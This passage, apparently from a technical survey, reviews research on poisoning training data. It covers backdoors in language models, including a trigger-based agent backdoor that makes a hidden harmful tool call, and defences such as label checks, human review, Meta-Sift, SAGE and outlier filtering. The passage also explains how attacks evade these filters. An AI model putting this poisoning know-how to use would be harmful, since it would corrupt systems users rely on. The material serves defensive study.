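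The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when text is harder to predict. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents (about 420,000 tokens), the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training in models of every size, after they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

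A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. The researchers took a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and continued its training with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different poison rates reached similar attack success after training on the same number of poisoned examples. The amount of clean text used in earlier training also made little difference. However, poisoned examples were each less effective when many were packed into the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

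The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

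They then fitted a formula to these GPT-3.5 results, in which the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. By that formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number needed. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one describes the tested range but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

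The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only with respect to dataset size. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) 16-fold cut that number from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost removed Llama's backdoor, whereas clean data mixed in with the poison had little effect. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

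A model's learned response to a trigger probably persists partly because the trigger is rare. Training on clean documents that never contain it does little to make the model unlearn that response.

Seddik and Seddik (2026) give a more mathematical reason in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, which analyses a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α and flips their labels. As π shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as π^(−1/2) if the model can only reweight fixed features. If the neuron can adapt its feature to the data, it becomes a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4).

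If the dataset becomes 20 times larger while the poison count stays fixed, the first kind of model needs a trigger about 4.5 times as strong, and the second kind needs one about 2.1 times as strong. In experiments on three small image datasets, networks that learned their own features also needed weaker triggers at every poison rate. This helps explain why dilution offers weak protection in modern networks. It does not fully explain why a constant poison count is enough, because Souly and colleagues never had to strengthen the trigger as the dataset grew.

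### Later tests and exceptions

In *SilentCall*, the largest follow-up on fine-tuning, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to make an extra, harmful tool call once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, or with 750 when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the study by Souly and colleagues.

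Clean data had another effect, which helped the attacker. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. The clean examples apparently taught the model when to behave normally, which kept the backdoor hidden.

Other set-ups need far fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The attack became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. The number needed evidently varies, so *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) seems right to conclude from earlier work that small counts often, rather than always, decide the outcome.

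The behaviour an attacker wants to teach also matters. Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that harder behaviours need much more poison, at least if they must survive the later training that turns a model into an agent. With a rare string as the trigger and about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the training data, the attack worked on 20% of prompts in one 4-billion-parameter model. With 50,000 documents it worked on 0.8%, and with 2,500 on 1.4%. The last two figures come from single training runs, so the difference is probably noise. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents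 and their share of the data rose together, and their effects can't be separated. Larger models were more vulnerable on the same data. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poison, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones.

For indiscriminate attacks, the poison rate matters a great deal. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on randomly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise approximately followed a power law,

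Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate. In a smooth theory of learning the exponent a should be 2, so that halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

Halder and colleagues trace this to rare but informative examples. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples lets less poison through but also loses some genuine information. In their simplified model, where a higher q means that extreme examples are rarer, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of examples is comparable to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when examples are far more plentiful. For q = 3 the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second. Clean data therefore dilutes this kind of harm, and works better when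 there is plenty of it.

Some attacks on particular behaviours, including the fine-tuning attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), depend on the poisoning rate as well as the number of poisoned examples. The finding that this number stays nearly constant is well supported for certain backdoors. A threat model should therefore state both the number and the rate.

### What a fixed count means for filters

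Suppose an attack needs k poisoned documents in the final training set, and a filter catches a share r of whatever the attacker plants. The attacker must then plant

k / (1 − r)

documents. The table applies this to the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues, with the average document length from their experiments.

| Filter's recall | Documents to plant | Equivalent share of a 260-billion-token training set |
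|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.0003% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0016% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.016% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.16% |

A filter that removes 90% of random labelling mistakes has largely succeeded, but one that removes 90% of an attacker's backdoor documents only forces the attacker to publish 2,500 instead of 250, so that about 250 get through. The filter may still help, because publishing more documents takes more work and leaves more traces. Whether it stops an attacker depends on how easily they can publish text.

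The formula assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. This assumption fails if an attacker can test drafts against a similar filter and plant only the kind that passes. Recall of 90% on known attacks is then a poor guide to recall on the new attack. The assumption also fails if the attacker's documents are coordinated and share an odd phrase. A developer who finds one of them can search the dataset for that phrase, and recall might jump from almost nothing to nearly 100%.

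Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, which seems right for the gibberish backdoor. Their results give more reason for hope about harder behaviours. A filter with 99% recall would cut 500,000 poisoned documents to 5,000, and in that range their rare-string attack worked on only about 1% of prompts. However, they tested these lower amounts only with the rare string. The file-path trigger was far more effective at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and a filter might need much higher recall to stop it.

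## Checking labels, human review and trusted clean samples

How much of an attack a filter catches depends on what the filter examines. Labels are the obvious place to start, since a wrong label is a flaw whether it came from an annotator's mistake or an attacker. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the standard method for finding wrong labels and released it as the program cleanlab.

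### How confident learning works

The true labels are unknown, so the method estimates them with a model trained on the given labels. It assumes a version of Angluin and Laird's random noise in which the chance of a mistake can depend only on an example's true class. For example, annotators may mislabel leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but every leopard is equally likely to be mislabeled as a jaguar.

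First, the developer divides the dataset into parts, usually four, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth. After four rounds, each holding out a different part, every example has predicted probabilities from a model that never trained on it. These out-of-sample probabilities matter because a neural network eventually memorises its own training labels, right or wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained classifiers for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with between 8% and 58% of the labels wrong. By the end, the models disagreed with at most 1.9% of those labels.

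The second step sets a threshold for each class j:

t(j) = the average predicted probability of class j, over all examples labelled j

A model that is overconfident about one class therefore faces a higher bar for that class. Here are ten made-up emails:

| Email | Given label | Probability of spam | Probability of ham | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 0.95 | 0.05 | spam |
| 2 | spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | spam |
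| 3 | spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | spam |
| 4 | spam | 0.45 | 0.55 | unclear |
| 5 | spam | 0.10 | 0.90 | ham |
| 6 | ham | 0.05 | 0.95 | ham |
| 7 | ham | 0.05 | 0.95 | ham |
| 8 | ham | 0.10 | 0.90 | ham |
| 9 | ham | 0.20 | 0.80 | ham |
| 10 | ham | 0.85 | 0.15 | spam |

The thresholds are the average spam probability of the five emails labelled "spam", 0.66, and the average ham probability of the five labelled "ham", 0.75. An email's likely label is the class whose threshold it reaches, or the more probable class if it reaches both. Email 4 reaches neither, so confident learning does not flag it. A cruder rule that flags every disagreement between model and label would flag it, because it is labelled "spam" and the model gives ham a slightly higher probability.

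The third step counts given labels against likely ones:

| | Likely spam | Likely ham |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled spam** | 3 | 1 |
| **Labelled ham** | 1 | 4 |

The top row adds up to four, but five emails carry that label, so the method scales its two counts up to 3.75 and 1.25. The estimated number of wrong labels is then 1.25 + 1, or 2.25 out of ten.

In the last step, pruning, the method by default removes the examples counted off the diagonal, here emails 5 and 10. Other versions use the scaled estimate to decide how many examples to remove from each class, then remove those with the lowest probability for their given label. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining examples, giving extra weight to classes that lost many.

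Northcutt and colleagues proved that this procedure finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if two main conditions hold. True members of a class must receive its label more often than members of any other class do, and the model's probabilities must be close enough to the ideal ones.

### How well it finds honest mistakes

The method works well on random errors. Northcutt and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, and the default version found 86% of the flips with a precision of 67%. A model trained on the pruned data was 91.1% accurate, compared with 78.4% for one trained on all the data. Li and colleagues later tested the method with a newer model on eleven noisy image datasets, some with real human mistakes. On average, its precision was 85%, and it flagged 93% as many examples as there were errors.

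Natural errors can be much harder to find. In ImageNet, a large photo collection, Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged images by hand and found a real problem with 58% of them. That figure includes photos showing several objects and classes that overlap, such as "missile" and "projectile". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared the method with a human review of 40,000 scanned document pages. The reviewers judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated 2% to 6% and, with its default settings, found less than a quarter of the bad labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reported a poor match on CIFAR-10 between the errors people recognise and those the method flags. A likely reason is that the model learns annotators' repeated mistakes, like the cheetahs labelled as jaguars.

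There are also alternatives to confident learning that need no extra training runs. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), no method was best in every case, but one that averages a single model's predictions throughout training consistently ranked near the top. It works because networks tend to learn the correct pattern before they memorise the exceptions.

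### Flipped labels and correct labels

Confident learning can catch an attacker's flipped label the same way it catches an accidental mislabeling, because it does not use information about intent. If a spammer labels one advertisement "ham", a model trained on the rest of the mail will probably give that advertisement a high spam probability, as with email 10.

Cross-validation keeps a model from memorising the examples it checks. It gives less protection when the attacker plants many examples that share a trigger, because the model can learn the trigger from the others. Suppose 100 pictures of trucks carry a white square and the label "deer". Each of the four models trains on about 75 of them and can learn that a white square means "deer". It then predicts "deer" for the other 25, which matches their false labels.

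Confident learning detects wrong labels, so it isn't a reliable way to find poison that is labeled correctly. The contractor's emails already had the right label, so a good model would put them on the diagonal and keep them, as it would a picture of a dog with a faint trigger and the label "dog". If the changes to the picture made the model misread it, confident learning might flag it, but a developer can't count on that. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends using confident learning to choose examples for people to inspect when poison has wrong labels, and using other tools for clean-label poison.

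An attacker can choose which labels to flip so that the errors do more damage than random ones. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted a backdoor without changing any training images. They changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, choosing flips that moved the model in the same direction as ordinary backdoor poison would. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 1.8 points.

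In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested label checks against this attack with 3% of the labels flipped. They compared confident learning with two simpler checks, all using features from DINOv2, a public image model trained on unlabelled images. One of the simpler checks flags an image if most of its nearest neighbours have other labels. The other averages the features of each class and flags an image that is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. Each check removed the same number of images, about 6% of the data, and Dey and Islam then trained a new model on the rest.

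| Check before training | Attack success, trucks to "deer" | Attack success, dogs to "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |
| None needed (all labels correct) | 0.1% | 6.1% |

Confident learning did worst, although on dogs and cats it ranked the flips slightly better overall than class averages did. Its AUC, the chance that a random flipped label is ranked as more suspicious than a random correct one, was 0.959, compared with 0.951 for class averages. But a developer who removes 6% of the data uses only the top of the ranking, where confident learning placed fewer of the attacker's flips. A method can therefore have an excellent AUC and still leave most of a backdoor in place.

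The source of the features mattered more than the choice between the simpler checks. When the nearest-neighbour check used features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, its AUC on dogs and cats was 0.546, barely better than guessing, because training had already fitted those features to the false labels. With DINOv2 features, the AUC was 0.967. DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of pictures in CIFAR-10 very well, so its advantage may shrink on less familiar material such as medical scans or satellite images, which Dey and Islam did not test.

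They also gave an attacker the scoring code and let the attacker plant only flips that looked harmless to the class-average check. That check found 1.4% of the flips, while the nearest-neighbour check found 58.5% of them. However, switching to whichever check the attacker had not prepared for didn't produce a clearly safer model, and removing images lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points. The attack still succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, far below the 94.7% of the undisguised attack, so hiding from a label check made this attack much weaker. A better attacker might lose less strength, since this one could choose which images to relabel but not redesign the attack around the check.

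### What human reviewers catch

Researchers long treated human inspection as the final safeguard against poisoned data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a different attack used to poison 100 images in each set. Forty-eight professional reviewers from three data-labelling companies each examined one set, with three reviewers per set. They saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

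The human reviewers were good at noticing wrong labels. They caught 91.67% of the poison when the attacker had changed only labels, and an average of 89.2% in the ten attacks that changed both label and image. In the five attacks that changed only the image, they caught less than 14%. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have caught about 10%. The reviewers also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

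The next table applies these rates to one set of 1,000, assuming the same false alarm rate for every kind of attack.

| What the attacker changed | Poison caught | Poison left | Clean images flagged | Poison rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 92 | 8 | 82 | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 89 | 11 | 82 | 1.3% |
| Image only | under 14 | over 86 | 82 | about 9.5% |

This review would remove about a tenth of the data but leave the rate of clean-label poison nearly unchanged. It would greatly reduce the rate of wrong labels, and a remaining error rate of 1% may be acceptable if the aim is only to raise accuracy. The same rate is less reassuring against a backdoor, which can work with very few examples.

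The experiment used CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and reviewers might notice more in a large photograph. But many clean-label attacks are designed to make changes too faint for people to see, so sharper pictures alone may not help much. The figure for label-only poison is also limited because it comes from a single attack and three reviewers.

### Trusted clean samples

Many defences check the data, or the finished model, against a trusted clean sample instead of judging each example in isolation. This sample, also called a base set, is a small set of examples believed to be free of poison, usually 100 to 1,000 of them. Some defences use it to learn what normal images look like and then search for deviations. Others try out possible triggers on the clean images, or adjust the training so that the model does well on the sample.

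In published tests, researchers normally assumed that the trusted sample was perfectly clean. Zeng and colleagues added a small amount of poisoned data to the samples used by five well-known defences and measured how much this weakened them.

| Defence | How it uses the sample | Poison added | Measure | Clean sample | Contaminated sample | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Learns to recognise traces of triggers in images | 1 in 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% (guessing) |
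| MNTD | Trains hundreds of clean and poisoned models and learns to tell them apart | 10 in 1,000 | AUC for spotting backdoored models | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% (guessing) |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Does much the same, but adds the trigger to fewer images | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
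| MW-Net | Weights training examples so that the model does well on the sample | 20 in 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector worse than guessing. MW-Net, which was meant to resist random label errors, kept about half of its benefit even with a fifth of its sample mislabelled. The reason is fairly clear for I-BAU, which retrains the model on the sample to break the link between trigger and label. Each poisoned image in the sample reinforces that link.

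Human review that leaves 1% poison in the data still makes it much cleaner than the original, but a sample with that much poison would be enough to ruin the frequency detector in this test.

The chance that a random sample contains poison depends on the poison rate and the sample size. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of being entirely clean, and a sample of 1,000 has almost no chance. At a rate of two in a million, which is closer to the pretraining attacks of Souly and colleagues, a sample of 1,000 is entirely clean about 99.8% of the time. When poison is this rare, a developer can therefore get a clean sample by drawing one at random, but this doesn't make the poison easier to find.

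### Sifting out a clean sample automatically

When poison is common and no source is trustworthy, a developer might let a program pick the clean sample. This looks easier than finding all the poison, since the program can skip anything doubtful. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing scoring methods on CIFAR-10. Each method picked the 100 images it rated safest from the class the attacker had poisoned. The table gives the share of those images that were clean.

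| How the method picks images | Flipped labels | Clean-label backdoor | Clean-label targeted attack | Ordinary backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% |
| Closest to the class's average image | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Closest to a typical image reconstructed from a trained model | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% | 62% |
| Lowest spectral score | 82.7% | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| Highest loss early in training | 69% | 82% | 92.4% | 67% |
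| Lowest influence on its own loss | 72% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

Every method did worse than random choice against at least one attack. In the worst case, all 100 of the "safest" images were poisoned. Some of the failures make sense. For example, choosing images with a high early loss helps to avoid backdoor images, which models tend to learn quickly, but it also selects images with flipped labels, which are hard to learn at first.

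The researchers then proposed their own method, Meta-Sift. It rests on the assumption that poison shifts the distribution of the data, so that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on the poisoned ones. If so, a program can look for the split of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part do as badly as possible on the other. In symbols, it looks for the part B that maximises

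the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B

where θ(B) stands for the parameters that minimise the loss L on B. This is a two-level optimisation, because judging any choice of B first requires training a model on it. B must have the same number of examples from each class and contain at least half the data, which is why the method also assumes that poison is in the minority.

Meta-Sift cannot try every split, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one side. A small second network sets the weight from the example's loss. Meta-Sift first trains the main model on all the data for one pass. For each batch in a second pass, it makes a trial update of the main model, adjusts the weighting network so that examples with low weights have a high loss under the trial model, and then updates the main model with the new weights. It repeats the process, usually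 five times, and scores a randomly cropped, flipped or blurred copy of the dataset each time. The examples with the highest average weights in each class become the clean sample.

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Meta-Sift picked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of them poisoned, under all twelve attacks they tried. It did equally well on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three subsets of ImageNet. Existing defences worked about as well with its samples as with clean ones. For example, an ordinary backdoor attack succeeded 10.65% of the time after I-BAU was applied with a Meta-Sift sample, compared with 96.55% when I-BAU used a random sample of the poisoned data.

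The method stayed reliable with 40% of the data poisoned and failed at 50%, as expected from the assumption. Across all the attacks, it could certify only about 5% of a dataset, which is plenty for a trusted sample but too little to train a good model.

The researchers also tested adaptive attackers who altered the poison to lower its loss or raise its weight. Meta-Sift still selected no poison, but the changes cut one clean-label backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so avoiding it proved little. The ordinary backdoor still succeeded about 90% of the time, which makes it the more convincing test. It remained an open question whether someone can design poison that stays effective and earns a higher weight than typical clean images.

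A clean sample may also lack the examples that matter. In the earlier case of refunds and tenders, a sifting program could easily build a clean sample from the 1,900 emails on other subjects, but that sample would contain no emails about either topic.

### Using verified poison as well as clean examples

An investigation thorough enough to show that some examples are clean may also prove that others are poisoned. Most defences discard the poisoned examples, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) keeps them for comparison. Its standard set-up for CIFAR-10 needs only 22 verified examples: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

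Because 22 images are too few to train a reliable poison detector, SAGE trains its feature extractor on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of images in 100 classes. The extractor is a network that turns a picture into a list of 256 numbers. During training, the program splits each batch into reference images with known labels and query images. It predicts each query's label by a vote among the references, giving more weight to images that are more similar to the query. The extractor can lower its loss only by giving images of the same class similar numbers.

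To check a suspicious dataset, SAGE freezes the extractor and uses the same vote with the 22 verified examples as references. For an image x, the score is

s(x) = Σ w(j) × g(j) / Σ w(j), with w(j) = exp(τ × similarity of x and j)

where g(j) is 1 if reference j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how quickly a vote loses weight as similarity falls. SAGE removes x if the score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 references gets 2/22, or 0.09, and stays. If x is equally similar to all the clean references, it must be closer to the poisoned ones by ln(10)/τ before SAGE removes it. With τ at 13, a value from some of the training runs, that is about 0.18 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

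Han and colleagues tested three targeted attacks, each with 500 clean-label poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images, at most 2% of the data, and between a third and a half of these were not poisoned. Attack success fell from 15–100% without a defence to 0–5% with SAGE. For comparison, they used Meta-Sift as a filter by removing its 1,000 lowest-ranked images. This removed at most 21% of the poisons, but Meta-Sift is designed to find a small clean set, so this result is little evidence of how well it does that.

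The success rates are harder to interpret for one of the attacks, gradient matching, in which the victims trained their models from scratch. Every defence against it lowered the model's accuracy by about four points or more. Even a nearest-neighbour filter that removed only about 0.5% of the images had this effect, and it cut attack success to 10% or less despite finding few poisons. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so something else in the retraining may have weakened the attack. The number of poisons found is therefore stronger evidence for SAGE than the fall in attack success.

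SAGE was less effective against backdoors. In four clean-label attacks that poisoned 1% of the training set, it cut the success rate from about 90% to 13% and 27% in two, and from about 94% to 34% and 46% in the other two. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, but that still reduced a targeted attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The balance of clean references across classes mattered more than their number. SAGE removed about 200 clean images when the references were spread evenly across all classes, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. If a clean image has no clean reference from its own class, the reference it most resembles may well be a poisoned one.

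Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a poisoned image among the clean references, the weakness that Zeng and colleagues exposed in older defences. The formula suggests that SAGE could tolerate one such mistake. A poisoned image equally similar to the two known poisons and the misjudged one, and unlike everything else, would score 2/3 and still be removed. With two mistakes it would score exactly 0.5, and with three it would not be removed.

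They did not test adaptive attackers either. An attacker who doesn't know the references cannot easily design poison to avoid them. But SAGE relies on unknown poisons resembling the known ones, and an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would weaken each one. All the experiments also used ordinary photographs, similar to those used to train the extractor.

SAGE's hardest requirement to meet in practice may be the two verified poisoned examples. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to examine about 200 random images to find two. Inspectors who catch 14% of clean-label poison, the best rate among reviewers in the 2022 study, would need to examine about 1,400, and they would also raise some 130 false alarms for an expert to clear. Random inspection is hopeless at the poison rates used in the language-model experiments. SAGE is therefore better suited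 to cleaning up after a known attack, when investigators already have a few of the attacker's examples, than to detecting one.

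## Filtering out unusual examples

Outlier filtering removes unusual examples before training. Unlike SAGE, it does not need verified examples of poison, which most developers do not have. It relies on the idea that poison has to look different from clean data to change a model much. Garbled text and faulty sensor readings also look different, so the same filter might remove them along with the poison.

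### Five ways to score an example

A developer first fits a description of normal data to the whole dataset, including any poison, because nobody knows which examples are clean. The filter then scores each example by how badly it matches the description. The developer discards the examples that score above a threshold, for example the top 5% of each class, and trains the model on the rest.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five common scores in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). In the formulas below, x is an example's list of features, y is its label, μ(y) is the average of all examples with that label, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

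| Score | Formula | Examples with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | ‖x − μ(y)‖ | Far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ(spam) − μ(ham)) · (x − μ(y)) | Far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | L(θ, x, y), with θ trained on all the data | Badly predicted by the model |
| Distance from the main subspace | ‖x − Px‖, where Px is the nearest point to x in the subspace | Not explained by the few directions in which the data varies most |
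| Distance to the k-th neighbour | ‖x − x(k)‖, where x(k) is the k-th closest example | Isolated |

The slab score ignores differences that do not help separate spam from ham. For the subspace score, Koh and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 95% of the variation, and for the neighbour score they set k to 5.

This made-up spam class has five clean emails, each described by its number of exclamation marks and number of links. The attacker first adds one poisoned email, then a second one close to it. The table shows the distances to the class centre and to the nearest neighbour (k = 1) in each case.

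| Email | Exclamation marks | Links | Centre, one poison | Neighbour, one poison | Centre, two poisons | Neighbour, two poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Poison 1 | 11 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Poison 2 | 13 | 5 | – | – | 6.0 | 2.0 |

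With one poisoned email, the class centre is at 6 exclamation marks and 5 links. The poisoned email's distance from the centre is √((11 − 6)² + (5 − 5)²) = 5. This distance and the email's neighbour score are both the highest in the class, so either filter would remove it.

The second poisoned email gives the first one a close neighbour. Both now have lower neighbour scores than any clean email, so a filter that discards the two most isolated emails discards two clean ones. The centre score still picks out Poison 2, but the two poisoned emails have moved the centre to 7 exclamation marks, so A and C now look more suspicious than Poison 1. The centre moved this far because two of the seven emails in the class are poisoned, and with 3% poison it would barely move.

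### Attacks built to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues studied indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Their attacker knew the clean data, the test set and how the defender would train, and could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter discarded 5% of every class, more examples in total than the attacker had added. The researchers tested each filter separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that stopped it best.

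| Dataset | Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison and a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Photo of a dog or a fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

On the Enron dataset, about 124 planted emails in a training set of 4,137 multiplied the error by eight. The researchers also tried older attacks that didn't account for filters, and none of them got past all five filters.

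The new attacks succeeded partly because they grouped their poison. As in the example above, points in a group are each other's neighbours. A group can also add enough variation to the data to become part of the main subspace. Its loss falls during training because fitting a whole group reduces the model's total loss more than fitting one odd point. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping need not weaken an attack on the kinds of two-class linear model they studied. If the poison must stay within a fixed boundary of a suitable shape, an attacker can achieve as much with copies of just two points, one in each class, as with many scattered points. A developer could delete exact copies, but an attacker could avoid this by making small random changes that keep the points close together.

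Grouping poisoned points together does not get them past the centre and slab scores, because poisoning 3% of the data cannot move a class average far. But the stable averages also make the filter's boundary easy to predict, so an attacker can search inside it for the most harmful points. The filter passes these points because, like clean data, they fall within the boundary.

Even so, some filters limited the damage. Without the centre filter, an attacker could place points arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab filter cut the achievable error by a few percentage points, while the neighbour and subspace filters did not reduce it further. On MNIST-1-7, an earlier proof had shown that no attack of this size could do much harm when both the centre and slab filters were in place. The room that the boundary leaves for harmful points evidently depends on the dataset, probably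 on how many features it has and how clearly its classes separate.

The planted emails might still look strange to a person, since their word counts need not match any grammatical sentence. Clean-label poison, by contrast, fools people but may still be a statistical outlier. It therefore makes sense to use human review and a filter together, although an attacker could try to get past both.

### Filters for neural networks

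A white square in the corner of a photo barely changes the distance between that photo and others, so these scores work poorly on raw pixels. Filters for neural networks instead use representations, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes from each input in its later layers. The developer trains a network on the suspicious data, uses its representations to find and remove poison, then trains again.

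The first training run helps because a trigger very reliably predicts the attacker's label. A network that learns the trigger will amplify it, which separates the poisoned images from the clean ones in the network's representations. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports that the signal was too weak to detect in the original pixels but clear in the representations.

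#### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. In one test, the attacker put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". The network recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but it recognises the poisoned pictures by a stop sign's features plus the sticker.

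Their method collects the activations (outputs) of the last hidden layer, separates them by class and compresses them to fewer dimensions. It then divides each class into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the mean of its points. In their experiments, k-means put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

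K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- Compare sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a small cluster suggests poison.
- Measure how well the clusters separate. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the other. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 worked on their three datasets.
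- Train a new model without the suspicious cluster, then ask it to classify the cluster's contents. If it calls most of the supposed speed-limit signs "stop", their labels are probably false.

The developer can also average the pictures in a cluster or tile them into a mosaic. A person looking at the mosaic sees dozens of stop signs with the same sticker, which would be much harder to notice when checking thousands of pictures one at a time.

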